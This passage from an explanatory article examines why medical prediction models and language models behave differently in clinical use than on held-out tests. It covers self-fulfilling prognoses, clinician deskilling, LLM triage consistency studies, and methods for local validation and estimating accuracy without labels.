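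These losses come from simulations, and their size in a real hospital would depend on how clinicians behave. But the mechanism is hard to avoid because clinical models learn partly from what clinicians do. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites models that used only administrative data and care-team activity from about 42.9 million hospitalizations. Without laboratory results, vital signs or notes, they came close to published benchmarks for models with the full record. If clinicians start waiting for an alarm before ordering tests, a model that relied on early test orders loses one of its best inputs.

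### Predictions that make themselves true

Unlike a successful sepsis alarm, which looks worse than it is, a harmful model can look better than it is when doctors give less treatment to patients with a poor prognosis. In small cell lung cancer, for example, doctors use prognostic scores to spare patients treatment they expect to be futile.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. It builds a model of six-month survival and reserves the therapy for patients with the best outlook. These are the patients with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the very people it helps.

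Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with slow-growing tumors and 100 with fast-growing tumors. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60 survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. While the hospital gives everyone radiotherapy, a model that predicts survival from tumor growth has an AUC of 0.60. After the hospital stops giving it to patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises to 0.71 because the two groups' survival rates now differ more.

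Calibration reveals a change here, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors and only 20% survived. But if the hospital attributes this gap to ordinary drift and retrains the model, it will predict 20%, its calibration will look perfect, and doctors will have even more reason to withhold the therapy.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a surprising result about calibration. Suppose a model is calibrated both on past data and after doctors begin to use it for treatment decisions. Then it either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients whom the treatment neither helps nor harms. In their setting, a model that improves outcomes has to lose calibration. The proof covers a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated everybody or nobody. It is still a good reason not to withdraw a model just because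 its predictions have stopped coming true.

### How clinicians respond

The effect of an alarm depends on whether clinicians act on it. In the sepsis example, if they have seen too many false alarms and act on only half, the recorded risk is 40% and the alarm prevents 20 cases instead of 40. The same model on the same patients can therefore have a positive predictive value anywhere from 20%, when clinicians act on every alarm, to 60%, when they ignore them all.

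Too much trust in a program causes a different problem, because clinicians can miss what they would have found on their own. Suppose a radiologist and a program each find 80% of cancers and miss them independently. A radiologist who searches every image carefully and accepts all the program's correct marks will find 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%. One who checks only the places the program marks will find at most 80%. The program would score 80% on a held-out test in both cases.

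Clinicians who rely on software may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centers that had started using AI detection software for some colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centers introduced the software. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

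A fall of six percentage points matters to patients, and it remained after statistical adjustment. But procedures were not assigned at random, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. Seasonal or other trends could also have contributed. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* urges caution for such reasons.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software, and counted the procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

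| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with the software, but neither group performed significantly differently after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work. The loss of skill may therefore be real but temporary. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with experience over that time.

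The trial doesn't rule out harm, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a drop from 28.3% to about 23%. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they had little reason to depend on it. The Polish result is a warning worth following up, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill.

### Can randomized use or causal models fill the gap?

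Records from before deployment can't contain these effects, because no clinician had yet seen the model's output. In the sepsis example, perfect records from that period would show the true risk at the time, 60%, but not how often clinicians would act on the alarm or how well they would work without it a year later.

Randomized trials can measure the combined result. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomly giving some clinicians access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of the other clinicians' patients. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult had this design. Such a trial measures the effects of ignored alarms and misplaced trust as they occur in practice, and general drift affects both groups alike. However, its result applies only to the period studied, and it will detect a loss of skill only if the researchers also test clinicians without the software.

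Random assignment can also protect the data used for retraining. If the hospital withheld the sepsis alarm from a random tenth of flagged patients, it could keep estimating *r*₀ from their records. For every 100 flagged patients, 10 would get no alarm, and about four more would develop sepsis than if all 100 had been treated early. That harm may be acceptable while nobody knows whether the alarm helps, but it is hard to justify once the alarm is known to help.

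Causal modelling is meant to avoid this drawback by estimating *r*₀ and *r*₁ separately from existing records. Those records must include similar patients who did and didn't receive the treatment, and everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors treated the patients who looked sickest but didn't record how sick they looked, the treatment will seem less effective than it is. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital had always treated everyone, so its records contain no information about survival without treatment, however many patients they cover.

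Logging which patients received an alarm, as Vaid recommends, makes such modelling easier. Dropping those patients from the training data isn't enough, because the model would lose most of its examples of severe illness. Even with exact values of *r*₀ and *r*₁, the hospital could only place the recorded risk between 20% and 60%. Where it falls in that range depends on *a*, which the hospital can't observe until clinicians are using the alarm.

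## Why medical language models are harder to predict from test scores

A sepsis model takes the same types of measurements for every patient and returns one number. Chance in training may have decided which of many equally accurate models the hospital got, but once the model is frozen, identical values always give the same number. Language models are less regular, so a good score on a medical test is a weaker guide to how they will behave in use.

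### How a language model differs from a fixed classifier

Patients can describe the same headache in many ways, and they may leave out the stiff neck that makes it an emergency. A model's answers vary just as much. It might tell a patient to see a doctor today, but to go to the emergency department if their blood sugar is high. That advice is hard to mark as right or wrong until someone decides how urgent it is.

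A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a score *z*ᵢ for each possible next token *i*, and the software then picks a token at random with probability

*P*(*i*) = e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose the only possible tokens are "hospital" and "rest", and "hospital" scores higher by 1. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "rest" 27% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about once in 22,000 times. Each token affects the ones after it, so one unlucky draw can change the advice.

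A high test score may also partly reflect memorized answers. Many exam questions and teaching cases are online, and developers train large language models on enormous collections of text that outsiders usually can't inspect, so it is hard to know whether the test questions were in the training data.

Finally, the vendor can change the product without telling anyone. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 through their public websites in July 2026. They could see each model's name, but not its exact version, temperature, hidden company instructions or rules for routing questions, any of which can change without users noticing. Ordinary drift comes from changes in patients or hospitals, but here the model itself may change. Such changes need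 not affect accuracy. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), for example, concerns a decline in the disclaimers that accompany medical answers.

### Measuring consistency

Consistency across runs is the share of patients for whom a model gives the same answer every time someone asks the same question. Consistency across rewordings is the share for whom it gives the same answer to several wordings of the same question.

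Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients, five times for each, and is right 90% of the time on every run. Its consistency depends on how the errors are spread:

| How the errors are spread | Right on all five runs | Wrong on all five runs | Same answer on all five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 100 patients are wrong every time | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 820 patients always right, 20 always wrong, 160 decided by coin toss | 825 | 25 | 850 |
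| Every patient has a 10% chance of a wrong answer | 590 | 0 | 590 |

In the last row, the chance of five right answers in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If *p* is the chance of a right answer for a given patient, consistency over five runs is the average of *p*⁵ + (1 − *p*)⁵ across patients. An accuracy of 90% is compatible with any consistency from 59% to 100%, and asking each question once can't show where in that range a model falls. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) therefore counts only the questions a model gets right in every wording, and calls the difference between this score and ordinary accuracy a "reliability gap". For the five runs here, the gap would be 0, 75 or 310 patients.

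Scattered errors are the easiest to fix. If a clinic asked the model each question five times and took the majority answer, accuracy would rise to 99% in the last row but stay at 90% in the other two rows.

Consistency is of little use by itself, because a model can be consistently wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) tested the small model gpt-4o-mini on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. For urgent cases, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the agreement between runs from 0.44 to 0.91 with one of the two prompts. But at both temperatures, nearly every answer to an urgent case understated the urgency. For a swollen face with throat discomfort, the model usually advised self-care. The prompts told the model to behave as a layperson, which may explain part of this failure. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source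 Language Models* (2026), the most consistent model, Gemma 2, was also the least accurate, at 33.0% to 43.5%. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only to give the same answer when a question was reworded learned to give one answer to every question.

Newer models are fairly consistent when asked the same question again. Xiao and colleagues asked models 150 questions about breathing problems twice, about ten days apart, and physicians graded the answers without knowing which model had written them. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 88.0% of questions in the first round, and its answers were consistent for 94.0%. The figures were 81.3% and 89.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 74.0% and 84.7% for Grok 4.1. If ChatGPT-5.5 had the same 12% chance of answering badly on every question, its two rounds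 would have matched on only about 79% of them. Most of its failures therefore probably recur on particular questions, which makes them easier to find in advance. These failures matter most in emergencies, where its advice was not urgent enough for 8% of questions, compared with 22% for Grok 4.1.

### Exam questions without the familiar answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs that models recognize exam answers instead of working them out. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of the questions. A model that reasons through a case should still be able to rule out the wrong options.

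All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 93% to 84% and o3-mini from 96% to 79%. Both are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 81% to 43%. The other three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 percentage points.

Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models are more brittle than their exam scores suggest. That seems right, but the drop in scores may exaggerate how much the models depend on familiar answers. Picking the best of several options is easier than judging that all the remaining ones are wrong, and the study didn't measure how much doctors' scores would fall. All six models are also now old.

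Specialized systems still have this weakness, however. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology images, and the same substitution made their accuracy collapse. Rewording the questions changed between 8% and 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because changes from right to wrong were offset by changes from wrong to right.

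### The same symptoms in different words

Patients' messages vary more than exam questions. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) took 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit and changed them in nine ways that should not affect treatment. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, made the language more uncertain or more colorful, added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, and put whole messages in capitals or lowercase. Four models (GPT-4, Llama-3-70B, Llama-3-8B and Palmyra-Med) then advised whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician or receive a resource such as a lab test.

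Because sampling alone changes some answers, the researchers also ran the original messages repeatedly and subtracted that variation. On average, altering the messages changed the advice about managing at home 7.3 percentage points more often than rerunning the originals did. Colorful language had the largest effect, at 12.9 points. The models also wrongly told patients to manage at home 4.1 points more often on average.

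The MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7% to 9% increase in suggestions that patients manage their condition at home. In the underlying paper, that range describes how often the advice changed in either direction, while the shift toward home care was about 5 percentage points.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which can happen when one kind of error increases and another decreases. Suppose 1,000 patients write to a clinic, and a model wrongly keeps 50 at home and calls in another 50. If slang in the messages changes these numbers to 70 and 30, accuracy is still 90%, but 20 more patients miss care they need. Accuracy did fall by about 7 points in a separate experiment, in which the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, some through conversations with simulated patients.

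The researchers used a language model to write some of the altered messages and to classify the advice, so a few of the changes in advice may come from their tools. It would also help to know whether the same alterations sway doctors. Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, told MIT News that follow-up work found models "fragile to changes that human clinicians are not".

### How the form of the answer changes the result

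In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. They gave it 60 written cases under 16 conditions and asked how soon the patient needed care. It recommended less urgent care than the emergency department in 52% of its answers to emergencies. When friends or family played down the symptoms, its advice on borderline cases shifted, mostly toward less urgent care.

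The 52% comes from only four of the 60 cases, two of severe asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran all 60 through six newer general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts fixed and varied the wording and the answer format.

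| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Emergency answers not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one of four letters | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording, one of four letters | 84.4% | 21% |

The overall score changed by less than six points while the failure rate in emergencies tripled. Yet every free-text "failure" was advice to see a doctor soon. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically recommended checking blood sugar and ketones immediately, seeing a doctor that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. The scoring rules classified this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours". The effect was reversed in an earlier experiment with another asthma case, where GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models recommended emergency care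 every time in free text but no more than 24% of the time when they had to pick a letter.

Of all the free-text answers, 60% depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that triage is a conversation, so a test that stops after one message can't show what the patient would finally have done. They also ran two of the emergency cases on two models, though not on ChatGPT Health itself, under all 16 original conditions, including those in which relatives played down the symptoms. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so for only 7 of 16 versions of the asthma case and 9 of 16 versions of the ketoacidosis case. Its advice varied particularly when relatives played down the symptoms, so that part of the original warning still applies to at least one newer model.

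### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whole conversations in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in written scenarios and say which conditions might be responsible and what level of care they needed, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors wrote ten new scenarios for the study, so the models could not have memorized them.

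The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Named one during a conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right level of care when working alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. Those who used their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming one. Each group chose the right level of care in roughly 43% of cases.

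Information got lost in both directions between the participants and the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models then offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions, about a third of them relevant, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones. Two people sent nearly identical descriptions of a brain hemorrhage, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

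The usual tests did not predict these results. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on matching MedQA questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real people, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated to that of real participants across the scenarios. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models at naming conditions on its own but named them most often in conversation, although the differences in conversation are within the margin of error.

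The drop from about 95% to less than 35% probably overstates the harm. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, which favors long lists, and participants named only 1.3 conditions on average. The drop was much smaller for choosing the level of care, which determines whether a patient gets help in time. The models alone averaged 56% on this, and their users about 43%. The participants were also not ill and had only a written scenario, whereas someone with a real headache can notice a symptom that the chatbot asks about.

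### Evidence from clinics

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with real patients at a Boston clinic. In the study, 100 adults chatted with Google's AMIE, a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asks about symptoms, tracks what information is still missing, and summarizes what it has gathered so that the patient can correct it. It suggests possible diagnoses only after these steps.

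Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one for safety. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one, taken from the patient's chart eight weeks later. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found its treatment plans less practical and less cost-effective.

The study shows that a language model can gather a usable history from real patients under close supervision, but not what would happen without that supervision. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. The clinic's staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or could use only a phone. The study had no comparison group, and every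 patient then saw a doctor, so nobody had to decide what to do from the chat alone.

Randomized evidence from clinics is more modest. In the Kenyan trial, patients did about as well without AI Consult as with it. AI Consult advises clinicians, who can make up for what a model lacks but may also come to rely on it too much.

### Will more capable models close the gap?

The evidence is mixed on whether this variation will disappear as models improve. Two results suggest it might. The reasoning models lost the least accuracy when Bedi and colleagues altered the exam questions, and ChatGPT-5.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent model in the respiratory study. But progress is uneven. In one set of results from *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 each recognized all 28 emergencies, but their overall accuracy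 was only 42.0% and 45.5%, respectively.

The other view is that the gap between test scores and performance in use comes from the interaction with people. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that test questions describe cases already put into clear words, whereas patients have to find those words themselves. In a study of 21 models described in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*, models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time with complete information, but failed to produce an adequate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time. However, *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* reports that adding a dialogue to simulated emergency cases cut GPT-5.2's under-triage by 80%.

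Users may also fail to benefit from a better answer because they can't tell that it is better. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. The sample is very small, but the result fits the trouble Bean's participants had choosing among the conditions they were offered.

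The second view explains the public's results better. Models working alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could have added at most five percentage points. Any large improvement for users has to come from the conversation. However, a more capable model might also be better at conversation, for instance by asking about symptoms the patient left out. In the tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, 37% of free-text answers included a question for the patient. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains in newer models will carry over to real users.

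Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to either an older or a newer model, and to either an ordinary chat or an interview like AMIE's. They would also need to test each model alone on the same scenarios. *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026) used similar random assignment outside medicine, giving people assistants of three different sizes for the same task.

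If users' results depend mainly on the model's capability, people who use the newer model in an ordinary chat should choose the right level of care nearly as often as the model does alone. If the newer model scores much higher alone but its users still choose correctly about 43% of the time, the gap comes from how people and the model interact. If the interview helps users of the older model as much as a newer model would, developers should work on the interview first. With 600 responses in each group, as in Bean's study, a difference of ten percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

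A cheaper test would be to replay the messages from Bean's participants to newer models, many times each. If a model recommended emergency care on every run for both descriptions of the brain hemorrhage, that would be good evidence that its answers vary less than the older models' did. But a replay can't show how participants would have answered a newer model's questions, or whether they would have followed its advice.

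## How predictability is tested before deployment

A held-out test can't show how a model will perform at another hospital or what clinicians will do with its output. Five other kinds of test check more of the assumptions behind the argument from good data.

| Test | Procedure | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | Run the finished model on patients from a source that took no part in building it | Whether other hospitals resemble the training data | Every hospital outside the test |
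| Local validation | Do the same with patients of the hospital that will use the model, and repeat it regularly | Whether this hospital resembles the training data, and still does later | Delays and gaps in live data, if the test uses past records |
| Stress test | Choose or alter inputs to probe one required behavior | Whether training produced a model that relies on the right features | Failures that nobody thought to probe |
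| Silent trial | Run the model on live patients and hide its output from clinicians | Whether the model works on data as they arrive | How clinicians respond |
| Randomized trial | Let chance decide whose care involves the model, and compare outcomes | Whether using the model helps patients | Other products, versions and places, and later years |

### No model is validated once and for all

People often call a model "validated" after it has passed one external validation. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, a guide for researchers, warns that some readers wrongly take the word as a sign of approval for clinical use. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that the label is never justified, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

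One model predicts which COVID-19 patients will die in the hospital. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The average AUC was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.63 to 0.87. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted, with an interval from 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital that adopted it could therefore see anywhere from less than a quarter to almost twice the number of deaths the model predicted. Testing the model on only one of the 24 groups could have given a misleading estimate of its performance.

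A drop in performance can also be hard to interpret. In a study of 104 models of heart disease and stroke, the median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in external validation. About a third of that drop occurred because the new patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and therefore harder to rank.

Some researchers declare a model validated if its AUC exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.7. EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, would have passed that test in Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, when its AUC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. But by the end of that period it predicted an average death risk of 7.6%, while only 2.8% of patients died.

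The number of validated models depends on the definition of validation. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* reviews seven models for dialysis patients with peritonitis, an infection of the lining of the abdomen. One of the seven met a strict definition of external validation, and three met a looser one. Nobody had tested any of the seven on patients followed forward in time.

External validation is useful even if no model is ever validated, because a new hospital can use a wide prediction interval to judge how uncertain it should be. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good, similar results from dozens of varied places would be reassuring, though they wouldn't guarantee good results at the next one. They advise developers to build models with data from several hospitals and to leave out each hospital in turn for testing, which gives an early idea of how much performance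 varies between hospitals. They also question journals that require "an external validation" for every new model, since researchers can comply by reporting the one place where the model did well.

### Testing at the hospital that will use the model

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test regularly, as software companies already do with their models. Many clinical models use inputs that reflect how a hospital is run, and Youssef and colleagues see no reason to expect such a model to work everywhere. If a readmission model did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, "one would have to question how that was possible". McCradden, London and colleagues also argue for local evaluation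 in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025).

A hospital that follows this advice learns how the model performs on its own patients and equipment, but getting enough cases is difficult. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. Epic's sepsis model ran silently at two small Massachusetts hospitals, which together needed more than 11,000 encounters to reach the bottom of that range because only 0.9% involved sepsis.

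A hospital with the same rate of sepsis and 5,000 encounters a year would need more than two years to collect 100 cases and more than four to collect 200. If it repeated the test every year, each test would include about 45 cases, and the Hoeffding margin for sensitivity would be 20 percentage points either way. The hospital would also need staff to extract the data and determine which patients had sepsis. Youssef and colleagues don't estimate these costs.

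Even a small amount of local data can help to adjust a model. But if a hospital has only 45 cases and uses them all for the adjustment, it has none left to test the adjusted model.

Small hospitals can still catch large errors with few cases. For example, Mia's preset threshold would have recalled almost half of the women in the Scottish mammography study. A clinic that ran Mia at that threshold on 200 of them would very probably have seen a recall rate between 38% and 57%, far above the normal 5%, without needing to know which women had cancer. To estimate sensitivity, a small hospital has to rely on results from elsewhere or pool its cases with those of similar hospitals, and pooling can hide a problem that only one of them has. Small hospitals therefore seem to need both local and external validation.

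### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Counting recalls requires only the model's outputs. Some methods also use the outputs to estimate accuracy at a new hospital before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis there. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a simple one called average thresholded confidence. It starts from labeled patients, meaning patients from the original source whose diagnoses are known:

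1. Give each labeled patient a confidence score. For a yes-or-no model, this can be the probability of the answer the model gave, so predicted risks of 10% and 90% both have a confidence of 0.9.
2. Find the cutoff at which the share of labeled patients with lower scores equals the model's known error rate.
3. Run the model on patients at the new hospital. The share with scores above the cutoff is the estimated accuracy there.

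Suppose the model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 labeled patients, and its confidence is below 0.7 for exactly 100 of the 1,000. If its confidence is below 0.7 for 180 of 1,000 patients at the new hospital, the estimated accuracy there is 82%. The method assumes only that the number of patients below the cutoff still equals the number of errors when the patients or images change. The patients below the cutoff don't have to be the ones the model gets wrong. On standard image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

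A single cutoff works less well when one diagnosis is rare. If a model is trained mostly on healthy patients, its confidence scores tend to be too high for "healthy" predictions and too low for "sick" ones. These errors can cancel out across all patients, so the estimated accuracy may be right even when the estimated sensitivity is far off.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with MOVAL, a tool that calibrates confidence separately for each possible answer. For average thresholded confidence, it uses one cutoff for patients the model classifies as healthy and another for those it classifies as sick. MOVAL then averages the results of several such methods.

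We can use calibrated probabilities to estimate measures other than accuracy, such as sensitivity. Suppose a model flags 60 of 1,000 patients, with an average probability of disease of 50%, and the other 940 have an average probability of 1%. We'd expect 30 sick patients among those flagged and 9.4 among the rest. The estimated sensitivity is 30/39.4, or 76%.

Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks in 6,572 settings, including artificially altered images and real ones from other hospitals and scanners. Two tasks were to classify everyday images. The other four were to classify skin lesions and to outline brain lesions, the prostate and parts of the heart on MRI scans. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true performance, on a scale of 0 to 100. For outlining, the F1 score measures how well the model's outline overlaps the correct one.

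| Task | Measure | Gap with best earlier method | Gap with MOVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy | 4.86 | 3.09 |
| Classification | AUC | 10.33 | 8.08 |
| Classification | Sensitivity | 19.37 | 15.84 |
| Classification | Positive predictive value | 27.32 | 24.10 |
| Outlining in single slices | F1 | 7.05 | 3.44 |
| Outlining in whole scans | F1 | 16.13 | 7.74 |

MOVAL cut the error by about half for outlining and by 36% for classification accuracy. (The paper's introduction gives 43% for classification, but the averages in the table don't support that.) An average error of three points is small enough to help a hospital decide whether to examine a model further, but a 16-point error in sensitivity is too large to rely on, since a clinic told to expect 85% could easily get 69%. The researchers chose a different combination of methods for each task and measure, so a hospital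 using a standard setting might get larger errors.

### What unlabeled data can't show

These methods fail if the link between confidence and correctness changes. Consider the earlier example of two hospitals that diagnose a disease at different blood values. A model that reproduces the first hospital's diagnoses perfectly makes no errors there, so average thresholded confidence will estimate its accuracy at the second hospital as 100%, but its diagnosis will be wrong for 50 of the 1,000 patients there. The blood values at the second hospital look just like those at the first, so the confidence scores do too, and no calculation based on the scores can reveal this concept shift.

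Garg and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose we know everything about the original data and all the inputs at the new hospital. We can then work out the accuracy of an arbitrary model there only if this information also determines the true link between inputs and outcomes at the new hospital. If two different links fit what we know, some model will be more accurate under one than under the other, and we can't tell which accuracy is correct.

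The problem arises even if we can rule out concept shift. At a hospital, the earlier model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% and flags 260 of 1,000 patients, 180 of them correctly. At a clinic, it flags 116 of 1,000. The disease may be rarer at the clinic but look the same (label shift), in which case 18 of the 116 are sick. Or fewer of the clinic's patients may have suspicious findings, but the findings mean the same as at the hospital (covariate shift). In that case about 80 of the 116 are sick, the same 69% as at the hospital.

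The clinic can't tell 18 from 80 by looking at the model's outputs, however many it collects. But it could probably find out by examining 30 of the flagged patients, since about five should be sick under the first explanation and 21 under the second. Li and colleagues likewise recommend checking a small labeled sample when a shift may be severe. They designed MOVAL for acquisition shift, such as a new scanner, and advise users to make sure the definition of the disease and the kind of patients haven't changed.

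### When doctors choose whom to test

Confirmed diagnoses can also mislead when doctors have tested only some of the patients. For example, the earlier model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 20% of older ones. If a hospital has 100 of each, and doctors test 80 of the younger patients and 20 of the older ones, the model makes four errors in each tested group and its error rate appears to be 8%. Its true error rate for all 200 patients is 12.5%. At a new hospital where 90% of patients are older, it would be 18.5%.

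Ulichney and Coston correct for both the testing and the change of hospital. Let *D* be 1 if doctors tested a patient and 0 if they didn't, and let *π*(*X*) be the share of patients with inputs *X* whom they test. Then

error at new hospital = average over old patients of [*P*new(*X*) / *P*old(*X*)] × [*D* / *π*(*X*)] × error

In the example, each tested younger patient gets a weight of (0.1/0.5) × (1/0.8) = 0.25, and each tested older patient gets a weight of (0.9/0.5) × (1/0.2) = 9. Each group has four errors, so the weighted errors add up to 4 × 0.25 + 4 × 9 = 37, and dividing by 200 gives an estimated error rate of 18.5%. The new hospital only has to supply its patients' ages.

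With such large weights, one more error among the tested older patients would raise the estimate by 4.5 points. To make the estimate more stable, Ulichney and Coston train a second model to predict how large the error will be for each kind of patient. They apply it to the new hospital's patients and use the weighted errors only to correct the result. This keeps the overall bias small if the weights and predicted errors are both roughly right.

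One study tested its method on US intensive care records, with one hospital as the source and three others with different mixes of patients as targets. In one experiment, the researchers simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true error. Their method had the least bias at all three target hospitals. Correcting only for the mix of patients overestimated the error, and the bias grew as testing became more selective. At one of the three hospitals, the results varied too much to show which method came closest overall.

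Another experiment used real results of tests such as troponin, a sign of heart damage. The methods sometimes gave very different estimates, but the study can't show which was right, because nobody knows what the untested patients' results would have been. When the researchers simulated a concept shift or an unrecorded factor that influenced both testing and outcomes, every method became increasingly biased.

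### Guarantees for a model's answers

Even with an accurate estimate of the error rate, a doctor still gets a single answer that may be wrong. Conformal prediction replaces that answer with a list of possible diagnoses, built to include the right one for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%.

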